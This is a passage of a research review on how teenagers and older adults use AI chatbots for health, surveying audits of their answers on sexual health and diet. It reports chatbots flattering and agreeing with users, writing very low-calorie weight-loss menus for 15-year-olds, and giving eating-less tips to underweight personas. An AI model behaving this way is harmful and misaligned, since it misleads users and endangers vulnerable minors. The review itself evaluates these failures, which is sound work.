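Adults who use chatbots for health do not trust them much. Recent users surveyed by West Health split almost evenly between trust (33%), distrust (34%) and neither. Only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of what they read, and 11% said that AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Teenagers appear more trusting. At least two-thirds of those in Bickham's survey described a chatbot they used often in terms such as "logical", "accurate" and "warm". However, they were rating it for all uses, not just health, and they mostly used it to look things up and understand difficult material. This is consistent with Common Sense Media's concern that teenagers who come to trust chatbots for homework also trust them for health, but it doesn't prove it.

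KFF found that 41% of people who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% said they were concerned about its privacy.

Teenagers and young adults often keep their use to themselves. Of those in McBain's survey who had asked a chatbot about their mental health, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Bickham and colleagues found that over half of teenagers had also sought advice from parents or peers on the same topics. These results are compatible because a girl can ask her mother about sleeping badly without mentioning that she asked ChatGPT first. Her mother then has no chance to correct ChatGPT's answer. None of these surveys reports how many older adults tell their doctor or family.

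Secrecy could mean that a teenager has nobody else to ask, but the English survey suggests that this is uncommon, at least for mental health. Of the 662 students who had used AI for support, 92.1% had also had help from somewhere else, and 46.1% had used formal services such as health or social care. Fifty-two had relied on AI alone. But these students saw themselves as having sought support, so they may have been more willing than most to ask other people too. A teenager with a secret about sex may also have fewer people to ask than one who is nervous about exams.

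The students who used AI were more likely than their classmates to be lonely, to have harmed themselves or to have gone without enough food. They usually used the chatbot in addition to other care, but 63.2% of them wanted more support than they had received.

### Seeing a doctor afterwards

KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other health professional, and neither did 58% of those who asked about mental health. Many health questions, such as how much fibre is in lentils, don't need a doctor, so not everyone who didn't follow up skipped care they needed.

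West Health found that 84% of recent users still saw a provider but, because of what AI had told them, 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made. The organisation projects this to roughly 14 million Americans, which seems inconsistent with its own total of 66 million users, since 14% of that is about 9 million. The figure also does not show whether those people were right to skip the visit. Some may have had a cold and saved themselves a bill, while others may have needed treatment.

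Older adults seem less likely to use a chatbot in place of a doctor. KFF reports that younger users more often went without any follow-up. Among West Health's users aged 65 and over, 43% liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor, compared with 69% of those under 30. Even in Reading Turchioe's very online sample, 93% relied on a doctor, nurse or other licensed professional for information about their health. If older adults who see a doctor regularly mention what a chatbot told them, the doctor may correct its mistakes.

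### Feeling helped and being helped

In Pew's adult survey, 95% of those who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, and 91.7% of users in McBain's survey said the same about mental health advice. Among the English students studied by Okechukwu and colleagues, only 55.9% found chatbots helpful. The answer options may explain much of the difference. McBain's survey offered "very helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", and two-thirds of users chose "somewhat helpful". The English students had a neutral option, "neither helpful nor unhelpful", which 31.4% chose.

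A high rating may also have little to do with the quality of the advice. McBain and colleagues suggest that it could reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Users also can't account for errors or omissions they don't notice. The girl in the earlier example, who learned only half the rule about missed pills, would probably have called the answer very helpful until she needed the rest of the rule.

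In Bickham and colleagues' survey, 59% of the American and Brazilian teenagers agreed that a chatbot's advice had helped them make a more informed decision. The researchers also asked whether the teenagers had acted on the advice and whether this had made the situation better or worse. Those answers are closer to a measure of outcomes, but they are still the teenagers' own opinions.

*Empowerment or disempowerment?* (Chen, Qian and Zhao, 2026), the most detailed study of older adults' reliance on AI, surveyed 860 people in China aged 61 to 76 who already used generative AI for health advice. The researchers recruited them through social media, community centres, senior universities and referrals, and 511 were 65 or younger. The sample therefore represents fairly young, keen users and can't show how common reliance is among older people generally.

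This group seems to rely heavily on AI for health advice. The questionnaire measured reliance with statements such as being used to following AI's health advice directly and seeing no need to check it against other sources. The median score was 5.3 for reliance, but only 2.3 for awareness that AI makes mistakes and 2.5 for questioning its advice, on what appears to be a seven-point scale.

Chen and colleagues also found that reliance was associated with higher "decision quality" (standardised coefficient 0.225), more strongly than questioning the advice was (0.098). They measured decision quality by whether people agreed that their physical condition had improved after following the advice, that they felt confident in their choices, and that AI helped them avoid pseudo-health practices. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely will tend to agree with all three, whether or not the advice was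 good, so the result doesn't show that older adults do better to follow a chatbot than to doubt it. One of the patterns the researchers classed as high-quality decision-making even combines strong trust and reliance with little questioning and little wish to decide for oneself.

The survey also collected data only once, so people may have come to rely on AI because they felt better, rather than the reverse. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and Chen and colleagues never checked whether the advice was right. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to show older adults a mix of good and bad answers, in a setting where nobody could be harmed, and record which ones they followed.

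## Are the answers on sexual health accurate?

Chatbots' answers on sexual health are mostly good, at least when the question is short, clear and about one thing. Audits so far have found more omissions and difficult language than false statements, but there have been few audits. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), which tested answers in Nepali, notes that most research on chatbots and sexual health surveys users instead of grading the answers they got.

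### Contraception

In *A Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Platforms*, Muluk (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and Google Gemini on all 30 questions from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' page of teenagers' common questions about birth control. An assistant asked the questions in Turkish on 9 November 2024, starting a new conversation for each and first claiming to be "a young person". Muluk, who is a gynaecologist, and a family planning nurse then scored the answers together from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness and lack of false information.

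ChatGPT averaged 4.38 overall and Gemini 4.37. Both scored lowest on completeness (4.13 and 4.07), and ChatGPT's highest score was for lack of false information (4.70). Every answer's overall score was at least "very good", but that score averages relevance, completeness and lack of false information, so it can hide a low score on one of them. An answer with 5 for relevance, 5 for completeness and 2 for lack of false information would average 4.0 and count as very good, even though a 2 on that last criterion can mean the answer misrepresents key facts. The high averages suggest that few answers, if any, were that bad.

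The questions were also easy. Thirteen of the 30 ask what a particular method is or how it works, as in "What is a condom?" Two are much closer to what a teenager worries about. They ask whether she needs her parents' permission for birth control and whether her parents will find out if she uses their insurance. The right answer to both depends on where she lives. ACOG wrote them for Americans, the assistant asked them in Turkish, and Muluk's scoring criteria don't specify which country's law to apply, so it's hard to know what a high score on these two questions means.

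Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer (2026) ran a harder medical test in *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*. In January 2026 they described ten invented patients to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians. One patient smoked and had a history of blood clots, and another took an epilepsy drug that interacts with oestrogen. Two gynaecologists, who didn't know which product had written which answer, found that all 30 answers included every point the team had listed in advance as essential. But with only ten cases per product, a product that fails one case in five would still get a perfect score about 11% of the time.

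One of the ten patients had missed two pills in a row. All three products gave the rule that the girl in the earlier example never learned. But the prompt stated how many pills the patient had missed and the hormone dose in micrograms, then asked how to counsel her. A teenager may not know the dose or that the number of missed pills matters. None of the ten patients was a teenager, as the youngest was 22.

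### Sexually transmitted infections

The newest audit, *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections. The questions came from Google searches, US guidelines and patient websites, and each model answered them twice on 11 July 2026. Two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases scored the 180 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Median accuracy was 5.00 for GPT-5.4 and Kimi and 4.88 for DeepSeek, and median safety was 5.00 for all three.

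A median doesn't show the worst answers, which matter most for safety. Miao and colleagues' graders, by contrast, judged about one in ten answers on bacterial vaginosis to be at least potentially unsafe. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues left out questions that needed judgement about an individual patient. They also reached the models through a programming interface and instructed them to provide accurate and safe health information, which a teenager using the app doesn't do.

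The specialists also scored how well the answers avoided judgemental or stigmatising wording. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the other two, which could matter to a 16-year-old who already expects to be judged, although no patients took part in the scoring. One of the 30 questions asked whether teenagers can get tested without their parents knowing. The graders marked the answers against US law, but the paper pools their scores with those for the other questions.

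An earlier audit, *AI Chatbots as Sources of STD Information* (Yıldız and Söğütdelen, 2025), seems to contradict these results because it rated ChatGPT's information on STIs "poor". Yıldız and Söğütdelen typed 11 popular Google searches, some as short as "herpes", into ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Perplexity and Copilot. Two urologists graded the answers with DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging written information about treatments. ChatGPT averaged 33.3 and Gemini 38.1, both "poor", while Perplexity and Copilot averaged about 42. The paper calls those two "good", but 42 is only "fair" on the scale it sets out.

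The low scores probably reflect poor sourcing more than inaccuracy. Yıldız and Söğütdelen also used a four-point checklist of authorship, references, dates and ownership, and ChatGPT scored zero on every answer. An accurate answer without references would score badly on both measures. The audit is therefore good evidence that readers couldn't check ChatGPT's answers, but it only weakly suggests that the answers were wrong.

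### The HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a very common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. For *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (2026), Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues posed as 22-year-old men and women in February 2025. They held eight conversations of 21 to 24 questions each with ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, a paid health chatbot. Some questions came from Google searches. Others, such as whether the safety data are fake, came from a scale that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies.

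The researchers coded the text by theme rather than scoring it out of five. They found no false statistics or invented sources, and none of the chatbots opposed the vaccine. The errors were mostly sloppy. Asked about vaccine safety, ChatGPT linked to a page on feminising hormone therapy, and Docus cited a study of the measles vaccine. Claude stated that no group has significantly more problems with the vaccine, then listed people who should avoid it.

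The chatbots showed a more serious weakness when the researchers asked whether someone who has had a life-threatening allergic reaction to the HPV vaccine should have it again. US guidance is that they shouldn't. Laily and colleagues report that none of the chatbots directly advised against it and all suggested seeing a professional, although their paper elsewhere quotes a Docus answer that does advise stopping. The researchers consider these referrals appropriate, but they look more like vague answers to a question that has a clear one.

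ChatGPT and Claude used the age they were given, and Claude pointed out that a 22-year-old needs three doses of the HPV vaccine. DeepSeek and Docus gave the general schedule and left the user to work out which part applied. Tailoring the answer to age matters more for teenagers, because healthy people who start the vaccine before they turn 15 usually need only two doses. A test with personas aged 14 and 15 would have been more revealing.

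### Reading level

Three of these audits measured readability with the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The first two rows below give averages and the last gives medians.

| Audit | Subject | School grade of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yıldız and Söğütdelen | STIs | Gemini 8.4, Copilot 10.0, Perplexity 10.1, ChatGPT 10.3 |
| Laily and colleagues | HPV vaccine | ChatGPT 10.7, DeepSeek 11.3, Docus 12.2, Claude 13.2 |
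| Zhang and colleagues | STIs | DeepSeek 11.9, Kimi 12.6, GPT-5.4 16.1 |

Every figure is above the recommended reading level of grade six to eight, and a 14-year-old American is typically in eighth or ninth grade. Vocabulary is part of the problem. Laily and colleagues found unexplained terms such as "fomite transmission", which means catching an infection from an object.

GPT-5.4's score of 16.1 is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues' program ended a sentence only at a full stop or similar mark, and it left headings and bullet points in the text, so a list without full stops would have counted as one very long sentence. A quarter of GPT-5.4's answers scored above 25, which doesn't correspond to any year of school. The two specialists found GPT-5.4 easier to understand than DeepSeek, but they are doctors, and none of the three audits had a teenager read the answers. The audits also didn't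 test whether asking the chatbot for a simpler answer would help.

### How a teenager might really ask

No published audit of sexual health answers seems to use messages written by teenagers. Muluk's "young person" has no stated age, and Laily's persona is an adult who spells well. This is a serious gap, because a real message can need a different answer from a textbook question on the same subject.

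One of the ACOG questions asks what types of emergency contraceptive pill there are. A correct answer names levonorgestrel and ulipristal and explains how they work. Now suppose a 15-year-old types, "condom split sat night its tues now n i cant tell my mum is it too late". (The message is invented.)

Most of all, she needs to know how long she has. The usual limit is 72 hours after sex for levonorgestrel and 120 hours for ulipristal. If the condom split at 11 p.m. on Saturday, she has until 11 p.m. on Tuesday to take levonorgestrel and 11 p.m. on Thursday to take ulipristal. It isn't too late, but she should go today. A clinic can also fit a copper coil within five days of sex, and the coil works better than either pill.

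Then she needs to know where she can go, which depends on what country she is in, and she hasn't said. In the United States, a pharmacy can sell her levonorgestrel without a prescription at any age, but ulipristal requires one. General-purpose chatbots are known to be weak on local facts. Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025) found this in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, using real callers' questions to a Melbourne clinic.

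Her question also concerns her mother, so a complete answer would cover whether a pharmacist or clinic will keep the visit private, whether she needs a parent's consent for a prescription or a coil (American states differ), and whether an insurance statement could be sent to her home. It would also mention that she needs another dose if she vomits within three hours. All three products in Psilopatis's test got this right when the prompt mentioned vomiting. The answer would also allow for the possibility that she hadn't wanted to have sex, without assuming it.

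That is a lot to fit into a reply that a frightened 15-year-old will read. The best reply probably starts with "No, it's not too late, but go today", followed by a question about where she lives. An answer could describe both pills correctly and get full marks for the ACOG question, but still leave her thinking it was too late.

### Purpose-built chatbots for young people

The makers of a purpose-built chatbot can include information on local clinics and consent rules, but most studies of these services measure how users feel about them. *Assessing acceptability and effectiveness of a pleasure-oriented sexual and reproductive health chatbot* (Njogu, Jaworski and colleagues, 2023) surveyed young Kenyans before and after they used one, between November 2021 and January 2022. Users felt more confident afterwards about discussing contraception and their sexual feelings with a partner, and better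 able to exercise their sexual rights.

Only 115 of the 301 people who took the first survey took the second, and the study had no comparison group. At the start, those who stayed resembled those who left, but they may have got more out of the chatbot. PSI, the health organisation that developed the chatbot, aimed it at people aged 18 to 29, so they weren't teenagers in the sense used here.

Confidence is useful, since someone who can't raise the subject of condoms is less likely to use one, but it is different from knowledge. *Mixed-methods, cross-sectional assessment of a client-facing, family planning counseling chatbot*, a survey of 280 users in Côte d'Ivoire with an average age of 22, also found that people felt more confident after using a chatbot. About 97% agreed that its information was accurate or reliable, but both findings reflect only the users' own opinions.

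Girl Effect, a charity that runs chatbots for girls in Africa and India, reports a 19% increase in sexual health knowledge in India on its page *our impact*. In Kenya, the share of chatbot users who reported using contraception rose from 47% to 53%. Girl Effect calls this "6% more likely", but it is a rise of six percentage points, or about 13% in relative terms. Other things may have changed over the same period, and people don't always report their contraceptive use accurately.

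The charity also ran a four-week comparison in South Africa between a generative chatbot and its older, non-generative one. According to Girl Effect's *AI and ML*, users of the generative version were 13% more likely to access information about health services and 17% more likely to know key facts about depression. A direct comparison like this is better evidence than a before-and-after survey. But the knowledge gain was about depression, not sex, and accessing information about services doesn't show that users went on to visit a clinic. Girl Effect also reports that 100% of the answers were safe. The charity told ICTworks that its evaluation system relies on a language model to check answers, so human graders need to confirm that figure.

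In a pilot described by Uzoma and colleagues, about 10% of 425 users booked a clinic appointment after using a sexual health chatbot. This is the closest thing to a measure of behaviour, though some users would presumably have booked anyway. A better test with adolescents began in May 2026. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, it compares communities with and without a mobile programme called AskDoki, with a target of 610 participants and surveys at the start and six months after the programme begins. The study will measure knowledge and intentions, but not pregnancies or infections.

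Many of the products in *Chatbots That Deliver Contraceptive Support*, a systematic review, only let users choose from a menu, so, as with Roo, good results for them may not apply to ChatGPT.

### What older adults want to know

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, Bourchier, Bittleston and colleagues surveyed 1,470 Australians aged 60 and over for *Older Adults' Behaviors and Preferences for Seeking Sexual Health Information* (2025). Since turning 60, 41% had looked for sexual health information, including 52% of the men and 31% of the women. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers ran the survey online and recruited partly through Facebook. They suggest that older adults' questions can concern vaginal dryness, erection problems, sex with a chronic illness or after cancer, dating after a divorce or bereavement, and intimacy in a care home.

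The last time these older adults looked for information, 74% consulted a doctor, nurse or other health worker and 43% used health websites (some did both). Over a third did not get a full answer. Among people who had never looked and gave a reason, 80% hadn't needed to. The other 137, about 9% of the whole sample, had wanted information but, like some teenagers, had not asked anyone, for reasons such as embarrassment, fear of disapproval or not knowing where to look.

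The 16 primary care professionals in England interviewed for *Sexuality behind clinic doors* described discomfort and lack of time, and their conversations about sex with older patients tended to start from a physical symptom. Older adults can ask a chatbot without an appointment. But the Australians judged a source mainly by whether a hospital, university or health organisation endorsed it and whether it named qualified authors, and a typical ChatGPT answer has neither.

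A useful chatbot would also have to correct mistaken assumptions in users' questions. In *Sexual Knowledge, Attitudes, and Motivational Factors Associated with Sexual Activity*, a survey of older adults, 40.9% thought that sexually active people their age don't need condoms, and 73.1% believed that conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure rule out a fulfilling sex life.

No audit seems to be devoted to sex in later life. Zhang and colleagues included one question about dating after 50, again without a separate score. *Comparative evaluation of AI language models in educating patients* put 12 questions on women's sexual health to ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek. Some were about menopause, but that often begins well before 60. *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information* comes closest to an audit of sex in later life. Its researchers posed as a man who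 has sex with men and had been treated for prostate cancer. They found no prominent fabrications in four chatbots' replies, though some links to support groups were wrong.

None of this tests the most obvious danger at that age, which is taking erection pills such as sildenafil with nitrates for angina. The pills are safe for most men, but the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. As with ibuprofen and warfarin, the chatbot has to ask about the man's other medicines, or at least mention the risk.

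### What the audits mean for the three views

Chatbots are accurate enough for minors to consult on standard questions about contraception, infections and vaccines, which weakens one argument for restricting access. Campaigners for restriction can still cite concerns about privacy, attachment and missed emergencies, and they can fairly point out that none of these audits tested a companion chatbot. Defenders of access can argue that a teenager with nobody else to ask would probably be better off with these answers than with none, but they don't yet have evidence that the answers remain accurate when a real 14-year-old asks the questions.

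The design view gains the most support, because the most common faults look fixable. A company can have its chatbot give shorter answers, explain the terms it uses, take a stated age into account, and ask when the condom split or what other medicines a man takes. The age settings determine whether the chatbot would answer such questions on a teenager's account or refuse them as sexual content. For older adults, the first step is to run the audit.

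## Are the answers on food and weight accurate and safe?

Chatbots answer general questions about food well, at least by the standards of what dietitians post on public websites. They do much worse when they have to turn general advice into amounts for one person. A teenager who asks for a diet needs the amounts to be right, and in the most detailed test so far, five chatbots wrote weight-loss menus for 15-year-olds that averaged about 700 calories a day less than a dietitian's. (Calories here are kilocalories, the unit on food labels.)

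### Weight-loss menus for 15-year-olds

In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (2026), Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal invented four 15-year-olds, a boy and a girl who were overweight and a boy and a girl with obesity. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity for a three-day weight-loss plan for each teenager, with portions in grams or millilitres. The messages were in Turkish and gave the teenager's age, sex, height and weight. They didn't mention calories or tell the chatbot to act as a dietitian, because a real 15-year-old probably wouldn't.

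A dietitian who specialises in children and adolescents wrote a one-day reference menu for each profile, and the team ran all the menus through nutrition software. Four profiles, five chatbots and three days make 60 daily menus. (The abstract calls them 60 three-day plans, but the number counts days.)

On average, the chatbots' menus had 695 fewer calories than the dietitian's, with 115 g less carbohydrate, 20 g less protein and 16 g less fat. The team estimated that about 95% of such menus would fall between 1,473 calories below the dietitian's figure and 82 above it. Vitamins and minerals showed no consistent pattern. The menus came close to the dietitian's on several B vitamins, but iron and zinc content differed markedly from one chatbot to another.

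Accounts of the study disagree about protein. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* reported that the chatbots recommended too much of it, and Bilen and colleagues themselves describe an increase of 19.9 g in their discussion. That is a slip, because their tables show 19.9 g less. Protein did make up a larger share of the calories, though, since the total fell by more than the protein did. The paper's regression results imply average totals of about 2,230 calories for the dietitian and 1,530 for the chatbots, which gives these approximate figures:

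| Per day | Dietitian | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2,230 calories | 1,530 calories |
| Carbohydrate | 250 g (45% of calories) | 135 g (35%) |
| Protein | 106 g (19%) | 86 g (22%) |
| Fat | 90 g (36%) | 75 g (44%) |

A gram of carbohydrate or protein supplies about 4 calories and a gram of fat about 9. So 106 g of protein is 424 calories, or 19% of 2,230 calories, and 86 g is 344 calories, or 22% of 1,530.

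Whether 22% protein is too much depends on the guideline, and Bilen and colleagues cite two ranges, 10% to 30% and 10% to 20%. The amount in grams looks fine against the usual American recommendation for this age of 0.85 g per kilogram of body weight, which is 76 g for the heaviest of the four teenagers. The shortage of calories and carbohydrate is more worrying. The chatbots' menus also exceeded the paper's standard of 25% to 35% for fat, but the dietitian's menus slightly exceeded it too.

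### One boy's numbers

One of the four profiles describes a boy who is 170 cm tall and weighs 89 kg. His body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is 89 ÷ 1.7² = 30.8, which counts as obesity at his age.

To estimate how much energy a boy uses at complete rest, Bilen and colleagues used a standard formula:

17.5 × weight in kilograms + 651

They multiplied the result by 1.55 for everyday activity and added a small allowance for growth. For teenagers with obesity, they then subtracted 500 calories a day, aiming for a loss of about half a kilogram a week. Without the growth allowance, this boy uses 2,209 calories a day at rest and 3,423 with everyday activity, so his target is 2,923.

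For the overweight profiles, however, the dietitian used a healthy weight for the teenager's height in the formula, and may have done the same here. A healthy weight of roughly 58 kg gives 1,666 kcal at rest, 2,582 over the day and a target of 2,082. This lower target fits better with the dietitian's four menus, which average 2,230.

The average chatbot menu, at 1,530 calories, would leave the boy about 550 calories short of the lower target and almost 1,400 short of the higher one. On either calculation, he would be eating less than his body uses lying in bed all day.

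Stephanie Partridge, a nutrition researcher at the University of Sydney, told Science News Explores that teenagers shouldn't restrict calories without supervision from health professionals, and that very low-calorie diets could raise their risk of disordered eating. The chatbots wrote the diet even though they had been told the user was 15. This is stronger evidence for the restriction view than the sexual health audits provide.

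### How much four menus can prove

The 700-calorie gap depends heavily on one dietitian's judgement. For the boy above, using his actual weight instead of a healthy one changes the target by 841 calories, more than the gap itself. Another dietitian might reasonably have written a smaller menu, though probably not one as small as the chatbots' average.

The statistics also look more precise than they are. Bilen and colleagues say they averaged each plan's three days before comparing it with the dietitian's menu, which would leave 20 results, but they used 60 in their tests. Days from the same plan tend to resemble each other, so the published 95% confidence interval of 595 to 796 calories is probably too narrow. With 20 results and the same spread, it would run from roughly 510 to 880, and the chatbots' plans would still fall well short of the dietitian's menu.

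All four teenagers were 15, above a healthy weight and otherwise unremarkable. A request for the same plan from a girl of normal weight would be a more worrying test. The chatbots were 2025 versions, and newer ones may do better.

Nobody has shown that teenagers follow these menus. Rebecca Raeside, who studies digital health at the University of Sydney, told Science News Explores that the young people she works with know the limits of chatbots and often combine their answers with other information. Stephanie Kile, a dietitian at an eating-disorder service, has patients who side with the chatbot against her. Both accounts may be typical of the teenagers each of them meets.

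A survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19, which Bilen and colleagues cite, gives some idea of who might be asking chatbots about food and weight. About 31% used the internet for information on healthy eating, and 10.5% had asked a family doctor. The internet figure includes ChatGPT use, which the survey didn't count separately. A quarter of the students wanted to be thinner, and about one in ten reported unhealthy ways of controlling weight, such as vomiting after meals or taking laxatives.

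### Questions about weight and appearance

Many teenagers want to know whether they are fat more than they want a menu. For *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) wrote scripts for ten invented users aged 10 to 15 and ran each through ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude Instant in the winter of 2023–24. People with experience of eating disorders helped finalise the scripts, and the team checked that the language was simple enough for a child.

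Some personas were just curious and asked what "obese" means or whether they should diet because their friends were. Others had heard a hurtful comment about their weight or wanted to look like their classmates. Two were already underweight and wanted to lose more weight quickly, and to keep it secret because they distrusted their parents and doctors.

The researchers read the 20 conversations and sorted the advice into themes without grading the answers, so the study shows what kinds of advice came up but not how often an answer was unsafe. Much of the advice was sensible. The chatbots discouraged crash diets, told personas who disliked their looks not to compare themselves with others, and in every conversation recommended talking to a trusted adult or a professional. When the underweight personas refused, the chatbots suggested ways to have that conversation.

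The same chatbots also gave tips for eating less. ChatGPT told one persona who had asked about dieting that "drinking enough water can help prevent unnecessary snacking". This advice is harmless for most people, but drinking water to hide hunger is a common habit in eating disorders. When personas asked for popular diets, the chatbots listed some, sometimes after the persona had given an age.

Neither chatbot asked for more information, though knowing what the girl had eaten that day might have changed the advice completely. Neither directed anyone to a regulated source of help such as the NHS, even when a persona seemed to be planning to starve herself. Most search engines show a helpline for searches like that. Sheen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should stop giving diet and exercise tips once a user mentions losing weight secretly, and offer support instead. They don't want it simply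 to refuse, because a teenager might then turn to a forum that encourages eating disorders.

These models are now almost three years old, and a company could have added the missing helplines quickly. But the wider problem persisted. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate got extreme dieting advice from a much newer version of ChatGPT.

### Better marks than the dietitians

The most favourable evidence comes from Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*. They took 100 questions that registered dietitians had answered on public websites and pasted each one into ChatGPT-4o in September 2024. Eight other dietitians then marked the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

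ChatGPT averaged 4.48 for quality and 4.62 for empathy, while the dietitians averaged 2.56 and 3.21. The graders rated the quality of 96% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, but only 3% of the dietitians'. The answers were about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference. Both sets averaged a tenth-grade reading level.

Four of the eight graders marked only ChatGPT's answers, and the other four marked only the dietitians'. If the second group was stricter, that would explain some of the gap in scores. The dietitians had also written their replies informally for a website, not expecting anyone to grade them. The "quality" score included clarity and ease of reading as well as accuracy, and the study did not record factual errors separately.

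Still, strict marking can't fully explain a gap of almost two points on a five-point scale. For common questions about food, ChatGPT probably writes better answers than those on an "ask the dietitian" page. That supports the access view, especially for someone who can't afford an appointment.

Chatbot answers about diet can be good in general and still include dangerous advice. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues asked five chatbots 58 ordinary questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, and all five gave some potentially harmful answers. Recurring problems included recommending unreliable sources of vitamin B12 and uncontrolled doses of iodine or selenium. Seaweed, for example, can contain far more iodine than a person needs, so advice to eat it for iodine is reasonable only with a warning about how much to eat.

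There is less evidence on whether chatbots change what people eat. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* reports that a pooled analysis of 19 trials found small to moderate improvements in diet quality and physical activity. An earlier review of nine studies reached no firm conclusion about diet or weight because the studies were small and short. For adolescents, Bilen and colleagues cite a review that found only five relevant studies, with few and mixed results on weight and behaviour.

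### Good prose, poor arithmetic

Chatbots can explain nutrition well and still write a bad menu because planning a menu also requires arithmetic. A model that has learned from thousands of menus can continue "120 g grilled chicken with" sensibly, and produce a menu that reads well, without calculating any calories. To get the day's total right, it has to know how many calories each food contains per gram, multiply by the portion, add up a dozen or more results and change the portions if the total is wrong.

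Here is an invented day's menu of the kind a chatbot might write, with approximate calories:

| Meal | Food | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 2 eggs, 30 g white cheese, 50 g wholemeal bread, tomato and cucumber | 365 |
| Snack | Apple, 10 almonds | 150 |
| Lunch | 120 g grilled chicken, 100 g cooked bulgur, salad with a teaspoon of olive oil | 345 |
| Snack | 150 g plain yoghurt | 90 |
| Dinner | 250 ml lentil soup, 120 g baked fish, green beans in olive oil | 400 |
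| Total | | 1,350 |

The day's five meals all look healthy, so a teenager or parent would have little reason to suspect that they fall more than 700 calories short of the lower target for the 89 kg boy. Doubling the bread and bulgur would add only about 210 calories.

*Domain-Dependent Performance of Human Experts and AI Systems in Pediatric Menu Evaluation* (Martin-Hadmaș, Sovea and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between description and calculation. The researchers gave food diaries from three healthy children, aged 3, 7 and 12, to 260 doctors and nutrition specialists and to 42 AI platforms, each tested in two configurations. Both groups judged existing menus instead of writing new ones, and the researchers compared their judgments with the consensus of a separate expert panel.

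The AI systems came closest to the panel on how varied and how processed the food was. On a three-point scale, their ratings of variety were off by 0.37 on average, compared with 1.15 to 1.36 for the human groups. But they judged portions less accurately than the nutrition specialists, and their calorie estimates were off by an average of 260 calories, even though the diaries gave the weights of the foods. The nutrition specialists who estimated calories were off by 148, and the doctors from non-paediatric specialties by 60. But only eight people in each of those groups gave an estimate, and those who did were probably better at it than those who didn't.

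The chatbots in Bilen's test may have struggled partly because they had to choose a calorie target as well as meet it. Chatbots can choose a target quite well if they have enough information. The review *Generative AI in Precision Nutrition* describes a test in which Lafqih and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash the laboratory results, illnesses and medicines of 52 simulated diabetes patients. Both models came close to an expert's daily calorie targets. Building a menu that meets the target is harder. Bilen and colleagues cite one study in which stating the target reduced the errors considerably, and another in which ChatGPT still missed targets it had been given.

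They also suspect that the low-carbohydrate diets common online influenced the menus. This fits an earlier study they cite, in which carbohydrate supplied about 23% of the calories in ChatGPT-4o's weight-management menus and 52% in dietitians' menus. A chatbot that looked up each food in a database and used a calculator could fix the addition. It would still need to be told that a growing 15-year-old shouldn't be on a fashionable adult diet, or to ask whether such a diet is suitable.

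### What happens when the question is misleading

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 prompts to each of five chatbots, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They worded the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation. BMJ Open published the audit in April 2026.

Two experts in each subject graded the answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary person to ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and another 19.6% highly problematic.

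The chatbots scored worst on nutrition among the five subjects. *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports scores of +4.35 for nutrition, +3.74 for athletic performance and −2.57 for vaccines on a standardised scale where higher is worse. The chatbots refused only two questions, neither about nutrition.

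Jeukendrup, a co-author of the audit, points out in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that writing on nutrition and sport is full of commercial claims and pseudoscience, and that chatbots learn from it. Open-ended questions also gave the chatbots more room to speculate or to present a weak claim as one side of a debate, and these questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

The audit overstates how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer, as its authors acknowledge, because most people aren't trying to trip the chatbot up. But someone who has just watched a video praising raw milk may well ask how much to drink rather than whether to drink it. Teenagers get a lot of their nutrition information from social media, so they may ask leading questions quite often without meaning to.

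### The man who gave up chloride

The best-known case of harm from a chatbot's food advice is that of a 60-year-old man, slightly younger than the older adults discussed here. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

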